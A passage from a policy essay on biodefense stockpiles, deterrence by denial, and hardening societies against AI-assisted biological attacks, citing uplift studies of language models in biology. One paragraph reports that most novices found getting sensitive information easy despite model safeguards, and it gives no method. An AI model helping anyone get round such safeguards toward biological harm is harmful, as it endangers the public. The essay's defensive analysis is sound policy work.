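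A vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones, while a respirator filters out almost any airborne germ, including unexpected ones. Masks still seemed a lower priority because hospitals could buy their own. The stockpile's spending therefore gave good protection against a short list of threats and very little against anything else. The list hardly changed between 2015 and 2021. Officials said they kept it stable on purpose so that manufacturers could plan.

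Even the favored products sometimes ran short. The government let about 20 million doses of a newer, safer smallpox vaccine expire while it waited for a longer-lasting freeze-dried version. When mpox, a related disease, began to spread in May 2022, the stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses on hand. The government owned much more vaccine in Denmark, but most of it was in bulk form, and the manufacturer needed months to put it into vials.

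### The respirators of 2009

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the stockpile issued about 85 million N95 respirators, disposable masks that seal against the face and filter out at least 95% of airborne particles. That was most of its supply, and most of them were never replaced. From 2015 to 2019, the department never spent more than $1 million on a single purchase of protective equipment for the stockpile.

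In early 2020 the stockpile had about 12 million usable N95 respirators and another five million that had expired. The health department estimated that the country might need 3.5 billion respirators in a severe pandemic lasting a year. At that rate, about 9.6 million a day, the usable stock would have lasted a little over one day.

Replacing the 85 million would have been cheap. At about $1 each and with a five-year shelf life, replacing them as they expired would have cost $17 million a year, or about $25 million with an average share of the stockpile's other costs. The larger figure was about 5% of the stockpile's 2013 budget. But at the estimated rate of use, they would have extended the supply by only nine days. Nine days might have been valuable to hospitals in New York, since the epidemic didn't reach every city at once. To cover the full year, the government would have needed a stock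 forty times as large, or factories that could quickly make up the difference.

Instead it bought ventilators and protective equipment for the stockpile during a worldwide shortage, committing about $5.5 billion in fiscal years 2020 and 2021. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), recommended that officials deal with the risk of relying on foreign suppliers and "just-in-time" purchasing, in which buyers keep little stock and expect quick deliveries.

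### The stockpile in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can't calculate the stockpile's readiness, because the health department treats many of the quantities as sensitive and GAO had to leave them out of its public report. The stockpile's role has also changed. After an executive order of March 2025, the federal government began encouraging states, cities and tribes to keep their own stocks of commercially available supplies, according to *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* by ASPR, the part of the health department that runs the national stockpile. ASPR offers these governments advice, planning tools and exercises. Its own priority is specialized medicines, and its *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that the national stockpile may be the only source for some of them.

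This division of work is sensible if states do their part. They know local needs, and supplies stored nearby arrive sooner. But it resembles the thinking before 2020, when the stockpile's managers gave masks a low priority because others could buy them. Most states must also balance their budgets every year, so they are under more pressure than the federal government to cut a reserve during a recession.

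The government has also begun to store ingredients for common medicines such as antibiotics and painkillers. ASPR's *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the first ingredients went into the reserve at the end of 2025, and that 14 companies are working with the agency to produce more than 30 critical medicines in the United States. Ingredients are usually cheaper than finished drugs and keep longer, so they are a good purchase by the holding-cost formula. In an emergency, however, someone would still have to turn them into pills and injections, which would take too long for a patient with anthrax.

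### Five other reserves

The pandemic of 2020 tested reserves elsewhere at the same time.

| Reserve | At its largest | Early 2020 | During 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 50 million respirators, 2,400 ventilators, three 200-bed mobile hospitals | About 21 million expired respirators; other equipment given away or unmaintained | Issued expired respirators and searched for ventilators |
| France | About a billion surgical masks and several hundred million respirators | About 117 million adult surgical masks and no respirators | Requisitioned, rationed and imported masks |
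| Canada | No reliable figure | Millions of respirators expired and not replaced | Spent more than C$7 billion on protective equipment and medical devices |
| Sweden | Dozens of field hospitals and large medical depots | A couple of field hospitals | Many care homes ran short of protective equipment |
| Finland | Large Cold War stocks, mostly kept | Masks, medicines and other supplies in store | Issued old masks, then bought unsuitable new ones |

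California's reserve is the clearest example of a stockpile lost to a budget cut. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger created it in 2006, when officials feared a bird flu pandemic, and the state spent more than $200 million on it. In 2011 his successor, Jerry Brown, faced a deficit of about $26 billion and ended the program's funding. The cut saved $5.8 million a year, less than 3% of what the state had spent to build the reserve. The reserve had no users who would have complained about losing it.

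The French government lost interest in its stockpiles after it seemed to have overprepared for the 2009 influenza. It had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, but the influenza turned out to be mild, and critics accused the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, of wasting money. In 2013 the state made employers responsible for stocking respirators for their own staff, but many did not do so. In 2018 tests showed that most of the remaining surgical masks were no longer good enough, and the government ordered about 100 million new ones, a small fraction of what it had lost.

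*Securing Personal Protective Equipment and Medical Devices*, a 2021 audit by the Auditor General of Canada, found that the country's health agency hadn't fixed problems with its emergency stockpile that internal audits had reported since at least 2010. The stockpile dated from the Cold War, and in the years before the pandemic the agency let millions of N95 masks expire without replacing them. In October 2026, six years after the pandemic began, auditors again found that the agency hadn't managed its stocks effectively, according to *Poor oversight and vague outlines* (Smith, 2026).

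Expired stock isn't always a sign of bad management. Canada bought 870,000 doses of a bird flu vaccine for farmers, veterinarians and others at risk, and more than 95% were unused when they expired in February 2026, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Bird flu response working, but risks to public and animal health remain*. If the risk was real, the doses weren't wasted, because they served as insurance. The agency responsible hadn't decided whether to replace them, although it had approval for the money. If a government stops stocking the vaccine, it should be because the danger has fallen, not because the last batch went unused.

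Sweden deliberately dismantled its reserves after the Cold War. It expected no major war, so it sold or gave away most of its field hospitals and relied on regular deliveries to its health service. The state pharmacy monopoly, which also had a role in emergency supply, ended in 2009, and nothing fully replaced that role. In 2020 the armed forces set up a field hospital in a Stockholm exhibition center, but it never received a patient. Ordinary hospitals added enough intensive care beds, so the loss of the field hospitals probably mattered less than the shortage of masks and gowns.

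Finland kept both its stocks and an organization to run them. Its National Emergency Supply Agency gets most of its money from a levy on energy, which protects it from having to compete for public funds every year. The agency maintains emergency stocks, oversees compulsory stocks of medicine and works with companies to keep essential production running, according to *Whole-of-Society Readiness* (2025), a presentation by Finnish officials. Companies and hospitals must store several months' supply of many medicines. They can use up older stock through normal sales and treatment and then replace it, much as Swiss households are supposed to do with their emergency food.

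Finland had a permanent stockpiling agency with steady funding, which had preserved its reserve of masks. When Finland opened the reserve in March 2020, it had masks to hand out while other countries were competing for them. But many were years old, and the agency had little practice at buying quickly. It spent millions of euros on Chinese masks that turned out to be unsuitable for hospitals, and its director resigned.

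### Would a better design fix it?

Defenders of stockpiles can argue that all these failures happened because governments bought the goods once, during a scare, and then neglected them. On this view, a reserve would last if hospitals used it every day, if factories stood ready to refill it, or if the equipment wore out more slowly. This is plausible for masks, but the few governments and hospitals that have tried such designs have had mixed results.

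U.S. law already allowed the government to rotate its stockpiled raw materials, replacing old stock with new, but as of 1971 it had rotated none of the perishable ones since 1962. GAO thought rotation might cost less than letting them deteriorate. When the government sold surplus rubber and other deteriorated goods, it got less than the market price. To avoid this, a reserve has to release goods while buyers still want them, which means giving up stock that still looks good.

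Ontario provides the best recent test because it both signed long-term contracts with local mask manufacturers and offered the masks to hospitals free of charge. Its old reserve, which predated these contracts, had mostly expired before 2020. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Supply Ontario* (2025) reports that in fiscal year 2024/25 the province bought 188 million surgical masks and distributed 39 million (21%), and bought 25 million N95s and distributed 5.5 million (22%).

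Most hospitals didn't want the province's masks. Hospitals received only 3% of the equipment the province distributed that year. About 90% of them already got supplies through one private organization that bought in bulk. Many health care organizations had also switched to a more protective type of surgical mask than the one in the province's contracts. The province's orders took nine days on average, while the standard for large medical distributors is two to four.

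The province wrote off C$1.4 billion worth of equipment between 2021/22 and 2024/25. It had bought much of that in a panic in 2020, so the write-off is weak evidence about rotation. The auditors' forecast is more relevant. They expect another 472 million masks, worth about C$126 million, to expire by 2030/31 if use stays the same. At the end of 2024/25, unusable equipment was taking up a fifth of the warehouse space because the province was slow to approve and pay for its disposal.

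Ontario's results show that regular purchases aren't enough when the users can ignore them, but rotation could still work. In Alberta and British Columbia, a public agency buys equipment for hospitals, so it could send them the oldest stock first without persuading them. Another option is to pay a hospital supplier to keep more of what it already sells. The American government spent $1.1 billion in 2020 and 2021 on contracts roughly like this, under which companies store supplies and distribute them when needed. A supplier with regular customers can easily use up old stock, but only of products those customers buy. Three-quarters of the American stockpile's purchases were for anthrax and smallpox. Rotation could help with common antibiotics that also treat anthrax, but not with most of the rest.

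### Paying factories to wait

Standby factories could reduce the stock a country needs, because the stock has to cover the monthly shortfall until production catches up. If hospitals need 10 million extra respirators a month and factories take six months to supply them, the reserve must hold 60 million. If a standby factory cuts the delay to two months, 20 million is enough. At the earlier cost of 30 cents per respirator per year for unrotated stock, the smaller reserve saves $12 million a year, so a standby contract is worth up to that much annually.

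Officials normally plan purchases for the American stockpile about three years ahead. For the 2016 review, they counted the stock in March 2016, finished the review in May 2017, and used it to guide purchases for fiscal year 2019. If a dangerous AI capability spreads four months after it first appears, the ordinary budget process is too slow to respond, but an existing contract might be fast enough.

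The most expensive American test of this idea went badly. In 2012 the health department awarded Emergent BioSolutions a $163 million contract to prepare a factory in Baltimore for pandemic vaccines. In 2020 it committed another $628 million, largely to reserve space there. But the factory lacked a staff with practice at working on that scale, so the company had to hire and train many workers quickly while making two different vaccines. In early 2021 ingredients from one contaminated the other and ruined up to 15 million doses. Regulators stopped production for months, and congressional investigators later estimated that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine were wasted.

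A factory that sells a product between emergencies avoids part of this problem. One in Holly Springs, North Carolina, built with several hundred million dollars in federal support, makes seasonal influenza vaccine and could switch to a pandemic strain. Its workers stay in practice and its owner has customers. There has been no influenza pandemic since it went into full operation, so it has not been tested in one, and its equipment would be of limited use against a disease that needs a very different vaccine.

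### Equipment that lasts

Reusable respirators have the strongest case on cost. They have a rubber facepiece and replaceable filters, and a worker can clean and reuse one for months. Suppose a nurse would use 125 disposable respirators during a six-month epidemic. At $1 each and a five-year shelf life, keeping that many in reserve costs $25 a year before storage. A reusable respirator that costs $40 with spare filters and lasts ten years costs $4 a year and takes up much less space. These inputs are invented, but disposables would have to be more than six times cheaper to change the result.

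Allegheny Health Network, a group of hospitals around Pittsburgh, switched many of its staff to reusable respirators in 2020. Within about a month, it had cut the number of people using disposable N95s by 95%. It calculated that the program cost about a tenth as much per month as buying disposables and disinfecting them for reuse. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings, because disposables were scarce and expensive that spring. It also comes from a hospital system that was highly motivated to make the change work.

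The rubber straps and filters on reusable respirators age, hospitals have to check that each person's mask fits, and wearers complain that the masks are hard to talk through. A government that bought millions and stored them in a warehouse could find in ten years that nobody knew how to use them. Hospitals that used them routinely would notice when a strap had deteriorated, and would already have fitted their staff when an epidemic began.

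## Did passive defense deter anyone?

A mask that expires unused may still have been worth buying if it deterred an attack. Deterrence would make hardening a much better substitute for a restriction. The respirator program in the earlier example could offset a 2.8-fold leak, but if it also deterred half of all attempts, it could offset a leak of about 5.7-fold.

*Deterrence by punishment* means discouraging an attack by threatening retaliation. *Deterrence by denial* means discouraging it by making it unlikely to achieve its aim. Passive defense doesn't hurt the attacker, so it deters mainly by denial. In a simple model, a calculating attacker goes ahead if

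chance of success × value of success > cost of trying + expected punishment

Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to an attacker, an attempt uses resources worth 10, and the chance of success is 50%. A government that also expects to lose 30 to punishment has an expected gain of only 10, so hardening deters it by cutting the chance of success to below 40%. A lone attacker who expects no punishment has an expected gain of 40, so hardening has to cut his chance to below 10%. Hardening therefore works best on attackers who already fear punishment, and worst where attempts take almost no resources, because even a tiny chance of success is then worth taking.

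Deterrence depends on how likely the attacker thinks he is to succeed. A good defense can't deter him if he has never heard of it, and a useless one might if he believes it works.

The model is hard to test because a deterred attack leaves little evidence. If no attack comes, the shelters or fear of retaliation may have discouraged it, or nobody may have wanted to attack. To distinguish these explanations, a historian needs records of what the potential attacker was thinking, or evidence that the attacker's choice of targets changed after some were defended.

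### Shelters and the nuclear balance

In his *Special Message To Congress* of May 25, 1961, Kennedy said that civil defense could not deter a nuclear attack. He argued that if American forces were sure to survive and destroy the attacker, the country didn't need shelters to deter him, and if it ever lacked such forces, civil defense "would not be an adequate substitute". Kennedy still wanted shelters as insurance against an irrational attack, a miscalculation or an accident, because deterrence, he said, assumes "rational calculations by rational men".

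By the late 1970s many American officials and analysts disagreed with him. In *Soviet Civil Defense*, a master's thesis, the army major Keating (1978) attributes the sudden Western interest in Soviet shelters to worries about the strategic balance and nuclear deterrence. That year President Carter signed a directive that treated civil defense as part of the strategic balance. In 1980 Congress amended the civil defense law to declare that civil defense enhanced deterrence, and in 1982 President Reagan put deterrence first among the aims of his civil defense program.

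The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) sets out advocates' argument that American shelters would help deter a Soviet attack. The United States deterred the Soviet Union by threatening to kill so many people and destroy so much industry that no gain could be worth it. Soviet shelters and evacuation would reduce those losses, perhaps to a level that Soviet leaders could accept, since their country had already survived the loss of 20 million people in the Second World War. American cities had little protection, so after a Soviet first strike, a president would know that further exchanges would harm Americans far more than Soviets, and might decide not to retaliate. On this argument, American shelters would make the threat of retaliation believable again by making it safer to carry out, and this would deter an attack more than the shelters' ability to limit what the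 attack achieved.

The paper also summarizes the case against shelters, which it disputes. Critics believed each side was safe because neither could escape retaliation. They argued that a government that protected its people would look as if it were preparing to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to overcome the protection. The danger would be greatest in a crisis. Emptying the large cities would take days, and the CIA estimated a few days of evacuation and sheltering could cut Soviet casualties by more than half. An enemy who saw the evacuation begin would have a reason to fire before it was complete.

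Heritage replies that civil defense threatens nobody, and that Soviet planners preferred to target weapons rather than civilians. Yet it calls the Soviet program "dangerously destabilizing" unless the United States matches it. Shelters that could embolden Moscow could also embolden Washington, or at least make Moscow think so. Equal programs might offset each other, as Heritage suggests, but two rivals are unlikely to build at the same pace, and whichever gets ahead creates the imbalance Heritage warns about.

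An attacker could also undo much of the protection by aiming differently. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reproduced by Atomic Archive, compares several studies of an American attack on the Soviet Union, including one by the aerospace company Boeing and one by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). Boeing's percentages are converted here into numbers of people, using a Soviet population of about 260 million.

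| What happens after the cities evacuate | Soviet deaths (million) |
|---|---|
| Official plans work fully and evacuees build hasty shelters (Boeing) | about 5 |
| City dwellers walk for a day and dig shelters (Boeing) | about 10 |
| The evacuation succeeds and the attack doesn't target evacuees (ACDA) | 25 to 35 |
| The attack targets evacuees (ACDA) | about 50 |
| Reserve weapons explode at ground level among evacuees (ACDA) | 70 to 85 |

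Blast shelters in the cities did worse. ACDA estimated that they might reduce deaths by only 20%, and that aiming more weapons at the cities could cancel even that reduction. Missile defenses had a similar weakness. Blanchard records that an enemy could explode bombs at ground level upwind of a defended city, beyond the interceptors' range, and let the fallout kill the inhabitants. An attacker who aims more weapons at a sheltered population can't use them elsewhere, but both superpowers had thousands to spare.

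The advocates' case depended on how Soviet leaders rated their own civil defense, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that outsiders didn't know this. The Soviet Union had the larger program for decades and never attacked. That counts against the strongest version of the advocates' fear, although it can't show how much risk there was. *Civil Defense Home Shelters* (Evans 1990), a thesis by an air force officer who favored shelters, found that the main argument against them was more than 30 years of successful deterrence. The absence of an attack suggests that the United States didn't need a working shelter system to avoid one, though shelters might still have added to deterrence.

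Kennedy's judgment still looks the best of the three. Even the CIA's most favorable estimate left Soviet casualties in the low tens of millions, more than almost any gain could justify. When the expected punishment is that large, changing the odds of success makes little difference.

### Gas masks in the Second World War

Poison gas is a better test, because many of the German officials who decided against using it survived to explain why, and historians have their records. Before World War II, Britain gave out about 38 million gas masks, including special ones for small children and babies, because the government expected German bombers to drop gas on cities. Germany had large stocks of gas but never dropped it on British cities.

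The masks must have made a gas attack less attractive. If most people put them on in time, a bomber could do more damage with explosives and incendiaries. But the masks didn't cover the skin, which mustard gas burns, and within months of the outbreak of war most people had stopped carrying them.

Britain could also retaliate. In May 1942 Churchill warned publicly that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it on German cities. The most revealing evidence comes from 1943, when Germany was manufacturing tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than any gas the Allies had. Tabun can kill through the skin, so masks alone gave incomplete protection, and if they had been the main obstacle to using gas, tabun would have removed much of it. When Hitler discussed the weapon with his advisers, the chemist Otto Ambros told him that the Allies could probably make such agents too, and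 in larger quantities. He was wrong, because the Allies hadn't discovered them, but Germany still didn't use gas. Fear of retaliation seems to have influenced that meeting more than millions of masks did.

Gas was also awkward to use. An advancing army has to cross the ground it has contaminated, and Germany's early victories depended on speed. Its supply columns relied on horses, which were hard to protect from gas. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argued in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) that neither the British nor the German military wanted gas, because it didn't suit the way each preferred to fight. By 1944 Germany was on the defensive and might have found gas more useful, but Allied bombers could then do far more damage to German cities than Germany could do to British ones. Germany also never had enough masks for all its civilians, which made retaliation more frightening. That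 shortage may have done more to deter a German gas attack than the masks people did have.

Other wars offer a rough comparison.

| Civilians at risk | Did they have masks? | Could their side retaliate? | Did the enemy use gas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Almost none | No | Yes |
| China, 1937–45 | Few | Hardly | Yes |
| Britain, 1939–45 | Nearly all | Yes | No |
| Germany, 1939–45 | Some | Yes | No |
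| Iraqi Kurds, 1988 | Almost none | Hardly | Yes |
| Israel, 1991 | Most | Yes | No |

The ability to retaliate fits all six cases. Masks fit almost as well, since the countries that could afford masks could usually also afford bombers. Only Germany helps separate the two explanations, and that case supports the retaliation explanation. The table includes no population that had masks but couldn't retaliate, which is the position of a hardened society facing a terrorist it can't find.

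### When attackers go elsewhere

Terrorists often have no cities or armies to threaten, so studies of terrorism come closer to showing what denial achieves with little threat of punishment. The best-known example is the metal detectors that the United States began using to screen airline passengers in January 1973. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) found that the detectors were more successful than better security for American embassies, tougher anti-terrorism laws under Reagan, or the 1986 air strike on Libya.

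*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined how attackers responded to new security policies, using quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. It predicts the count of each kind of attack from recent counts of all kinds, and tests whether the counts shift when a new policy begins. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, other kinds of hostage-taking and assassinations rose.

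*Displacement* is an attacker's shift from a defended target or method to an undefended one. The economist William Landes found that hijackings fell sharply over the three years after 1973, but he did not look at other kinds of attack. Enders later found a one-for-one shift from hijackings to other complicated operations such as kidnappings, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*.

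Later evidence is less precise. A 2006 review by Cynthia Lum and two colleagues, summarized on the Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website, pooled estimates from several analyses. More airport security was associated with about 6.8 additional non-hijacking attacks per period, but there was no statistically significant change in hijackings and other attacks combined. Displacement may still have been incomplete, because terrorist attacks are rare and their numbers vary enough that they could hide a moderate fall. Public Safety Canada reports an almost complete lack of high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism.

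Metal detectors are also an imperfect comparison for hardening. They keep weapons off the plane but do nothing once an armed hijacker is on board, so they are more like an access restriction than a respirator. A fortified building is closer to passive defense, but it too can displace attacks. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that attackers who switched from facilities to people may have caused fewer recorded incidents but greater harm to people.

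A defense that only displaces attacks can still save lives, depending on how deadly the attackers' next choice is. Suppose hardening discourages ten attacks that would have killed 20 people each, and all ten attackers switch to another method. Deaths fall from 200 to 50 if the new method kills five people per attack, but rise to 300 if it kills 30. A defense that led someone to use a bomb instead of starting an epidemic would be a great success, even though the number of attacks stayed the same, but one that led him to switch from a contagious disease with a vaccine to one without could be worse than nothing.

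### Do vaccine stocks change the choice of disease?

Public evidence on whether passive defense deterred anyone is very thin and comes from a handful of cases. The Soviet Union produced smallpox weapons on an industrial scale, and smallpox became more useful as a weapon after countries stopped routine vaccination around 1980. Soviet scientists also worked on strains of plague and anthrax that could resist antibiotics. This is what one would expect from a state that adapts its weapons to its enemies' defenses, but a military laboratory might have done the same work without a particular antibiotic stockpile in mind.

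Terrorists have shown even less sign of being deterred. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried to use anthrax and botulinum toxin. Nothing suggests that vaccine supplies influenced its choices. A vaccine program may even have helped motivate the 2001 anthrax letters. The FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who worked on the anthrax vaccine, and investigators suspected that he wanted to revive support for it. Ivins died before the case could go to trial.

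The United States has since bought enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Nobody attacked the country with smallpox in the decades before the purchase, so the absence of an attack since then is almost no evidence either way about whether the vaccine deters attackers.

To deter an attacker with a vaccine stockpile, a government has to let him know that it has a vaccine. But if he knows which vaccines it has, he also knows which diseases to avoid, and an AI system could help him find an alternative. The American stockpile's stable product list would have made this easier. Respirators avoid most of this problem because they filter almost any airborne germ. A government could advertise them without revealing a particular gap in its defenses, except perhaps diseases that spread through food or insects.

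### Deterrence by resilience

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report published in August 2026, makes the most ambitious recent case for deterring attacks through preparation. It begins with the weaknesses of the alternatives. The report supports global restrictions but urges skepticism about whether they will work, because AI and cheaper biotechnology are spreading dangerous abilities widely. Threats of retaliation are also weak, because investigators may identify the attacker late or never. The FBI took about seven years to attribute the anthrax letters to Ivins.

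Both premises are plausible. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* goes further, arguing that genetically engineered weapons would be nearly impossible to deter because they could vary so much and be so hard to detect or trace.

The Harvard report argues that early warning, fast response and quick recovery would reduce the harm from an attack. They probably would if the government built and maintained them, although its record with masks is discouraging. The report infers that attackers would then lose confidence that an attack would "succeed, scale, or deliver strategic benefits", and would be less likely to try. This follows only if attackers notice the preparations, believe in them, want something that the preparations can spoil, and have no equally good alternative. There is no well-documented public case of anyone giving up a biological attack because the target was well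 prepared.

Much of what the report calls resilience is denial in the ordinary sense, because an attack that does little damage usually fails to achieve its aim. The report presents resilience as an alternative to both denial and punishment, but its full program also includes DNA screening and safety rules for AI models, which are restrictions, and better methods of tracing an attack, which make punishment more likely. In *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI*, an interview with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, the report's lead author says that all the elements have to work together to change an adversary's calculations. If she is right, a country that hardened its society but dropped its restrictions would not get the deterrent effect she describes. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, also consider denial insufficient by itself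 against biological threats.

#### A state

The argument is strongest for states, which have definite aims and much to lose. In one of the report's scenarios, a hostile government releases an engineered respiratory disease that causes few symptoms at first but disables or kills people more than six months later. The government wants to weaken an enemy's army and workforce without the attack being noticed. Early detection would expose the attack, and effective treatment would keep soldiers fit for duty, so the government would gain less from it.

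If the victim could trace the disease, the attacker would also have to fear punishment. In a 2020 contest, a machine-learning system matched engineered DNA sequences to the right laboratory 81.9% of the time. But those sequences were plasmids, small loops of DNA that laboratories commonly use and share. The laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs are largely missing from the public collections used to train such systems. A president would also want better than 82% accuracy before retaliating against a country.

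States already have strong reasons not to use contagious diseases, so preparation may need to change their calculations only slightly. CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, attributes much of their restraint to biological weapons being unwieldy and imprecise. A disease can also spread back to the country that released it. An attacker could reduce that risk by hardening its own society first, and Sherwood-Randall describes to Goldsmith a state that secretly vaccinates its people before releasing a disease. The old argument about shelters and first strikes therefore also applies to vaccines. A large, secret vaccination campaign could alarm a rival as an evacuation would, while openly sharing the vaccine would make the campaign look less threatening.

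#### An organized group

Terrorist organizations and criminal gangs may have political or financial aims that good preparation can frustrate. Governments can also pressure them indirectly. NSI's (2024) review of research on deterring terrorists discusses "triadic deterrence", in which a government threatens the state that hosts a group, and "delegitimization", which attacks the group's moral or religious justification for violence.

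But an organized group usually has several methods to choose from, and the evidence from airports suggests that it would switch to another if one were blocked. Aum Shinrikyo turned to sarin after its biological attacks failed. Those attacks failed because of the group's own technical mistakes, not Japanese preparedness, but a strong defense might also push a group to change weapons. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, many fewer than a successful anthrax release over the city could have.

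Passive defense may do little to deter attackers who can keep trying. The Stimson Center (2025) concludes that strategies that rely mainly on defense and resilience to deter cyberattacks are proving inadequate. The simple model predicts this, because a criminal who can try again with almost no money or effort needs only an occasional success. A biological attack still takes materials, time and laboratory skill, so a lower chance of success should deter more groups. This deterrent effect will weaken if AI and laboratory automation make it easier to try again after a failure.

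#### A lone attacker who wants only to cause harm

The argument that passive defense deters attacks is weakest against someone who acts alone and wants harm for its own sake. He has no military or political goal for defenses to frustrate, may not expect to survive, and may know little about the country's preparations. Suppose hardening cuts his attack's expected deaths from 10,000 to 1,000. A state that wanted to disable an army would probably consider the smaller attack a failure, but he might not. The anthrax letters killed five people and infected 17 others, yet they frightened the country and caused billions of dollars in cleanup costs.

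A lone attacker might give up on biology if he believed that an attack would harm almost nobody, but the country would need very good defenses and he would have to know about them. He could also look for a disease that the defenses didn't cover. Sherwood-Randall accepts that lone attackers are harder to deter, and tells Goldsmith that this is one reason preparing to respond is so important.

This is close to Kennedy's case for shelters as insurance, which doesn't require the attacker to be rational, well informed or afraid. A government assessing whether hardening can make up for a leaked AI capability should therefore assume that lone attackers will make the same number of attempts, and count only the reduction in damage. It can reasonably hope for fewer attempts by states, but mostly where it can also threaten to retaliate.

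## How far could hardening contain an AI-assisted biological attack?

If preparation won't deter a lone attacker, it has to limit the damage he does. A few billion dollars' worth of equipment could give a country much of the protection it needs against a disease that spreads through the air from person to person, provided people used it in time. The same equipment would do much less against most other biological attacks.

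### What AI has added so far

The best evidence on novices comes from a laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to teach themselves tasks that model the work of building a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading AI models with the safety classifiers off. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

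So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. People with AI got further through nearly all the intermediate steps. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made people 1.3 times as likely to finish the core sequence, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 2.35. If successful attacks by novices rose in the same proportion, hardening would have to remove about a quarter of the harm to cancel the increase, or 57% at the top of the range. The respirator program in the earlier example removed 65%.

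AI helps much more with work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores existed. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Together, the two studies suggest that a lack of practical skill held novices back more than a lack of knowledge. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

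There is less evidence on how much AI helps experts. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and that 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. This shows that AI can help skilled people make something new, but the study had no comparison group, so it didn't measure how much difference AI made. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (September 2026) describes several cases in which researchers tried to use Anthropic's models for biology with potentially harmful uses. Anthropic detected and stopped these attempts, which it could do only because it hosts the models.

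The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old. Leading models have improved a great deal since, so a repeat of the trial with the best models of 2026 might find a much larger effect. If open-weight models lag as far behind the leading models in biology as they do in cybersecurity, anyone can now download a model about as capable as those in the trial.

### Why a leak favors general defenses

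AI restrictions usually limit access to a general ability rather than the recipe for one disease, so when that ability leaks, defenders don't know which disease to expect. Suppose an attacker can choose among ten equally harmful diseases, and the country has a perfect vaccine for nine of them. The vaccines prevent 90% of the expected harm if he chooses at random, but none if he knows which vaccines the country has. A respirator that blocks 90% of airborne particles does so whichever airborne disease he chooses.

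The biologist Kevin Esvelt argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2022) that a capable adversary can design around publicly known vaccines and drugs, so the only reliable defense is to prevent infection. *The Four Pillars* (Snyder-Beattie, 2025), a plan by the head of biosecurity grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, starts from two facts that no design can change. Any germ has to enter the body to cause harm, and one that causes a catastrophe has to spread widely, which makes it detectable. The plan's four pillars are protective equipment, cleaner buildings, early detection, and vaccines and drugs developed after the attack.

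American spending has mostly gone to drugs and vaccines that each target one pathogen. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, a policy proposal, calls this approach "one bug, one drug" and says that each product needs a new development program, which often takes years and costs billions of dollars. A good vaccine still protects better than a mask against the disease it was made for, so it makes sense to keep stocks against the most likely threats. But a government that expects AI to increase the number of possible threats gets more from equipment that doesn't have to be designed for a particular pathogen, such as masks.

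### Respirators

A respirator's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside, so a respirator with a factor of 100 lets in 1% of the particles. *The Four Pillars* compares five kinds of equipment.

| Equipment | Cost per day over six months | Price | Protection factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | 5–10 cents | 5–10 cents | under 10 |
| N95 (disposable) | 25–50 cents | 50 cents to $1 | 10 to 100 |
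| Reusable half-face respirator | 10–50 cents | $20–80 | 100 to 1,000 or more |
| Battery-powered respirator | $5–15 | $600–2,500 | about 10,000 |
| Sealed suit with its own air | $50–100 | $2,000–10,000 | about 1 million |

Disposable respirators such as N95s may not protect people well enough from the worst diseases. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) cites an analysis that found N95s wouldn't keep indoor workers safe from a disease as transmissible as measles. Reusable half-face respirators cost about the same per day and protect much better. Some newer models also filter the air the wearer breathes out, so they protect other people if the wearer is sick.

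How much protection would be enough? Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a report for the research organization RAND, worked it out for an extreme case. One of their examples is a hospital worker who spends 1,000 hours in rooms with one infectious person per 100 cubic meters. Each sick person breathes out 10,000 infectious particles an hour, and a single particle is enough to infect. To keep the average number that the worker inhales to one, the hospital needs

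protection breathing in × protection breathing out × air changes per hour ≥ 100,000

If masks cut exposure by a factor of 200 in each direction, they provide a factor of 40,000 in total, and cleaning the air 2.5 times an hour provides the rest of the reduction.

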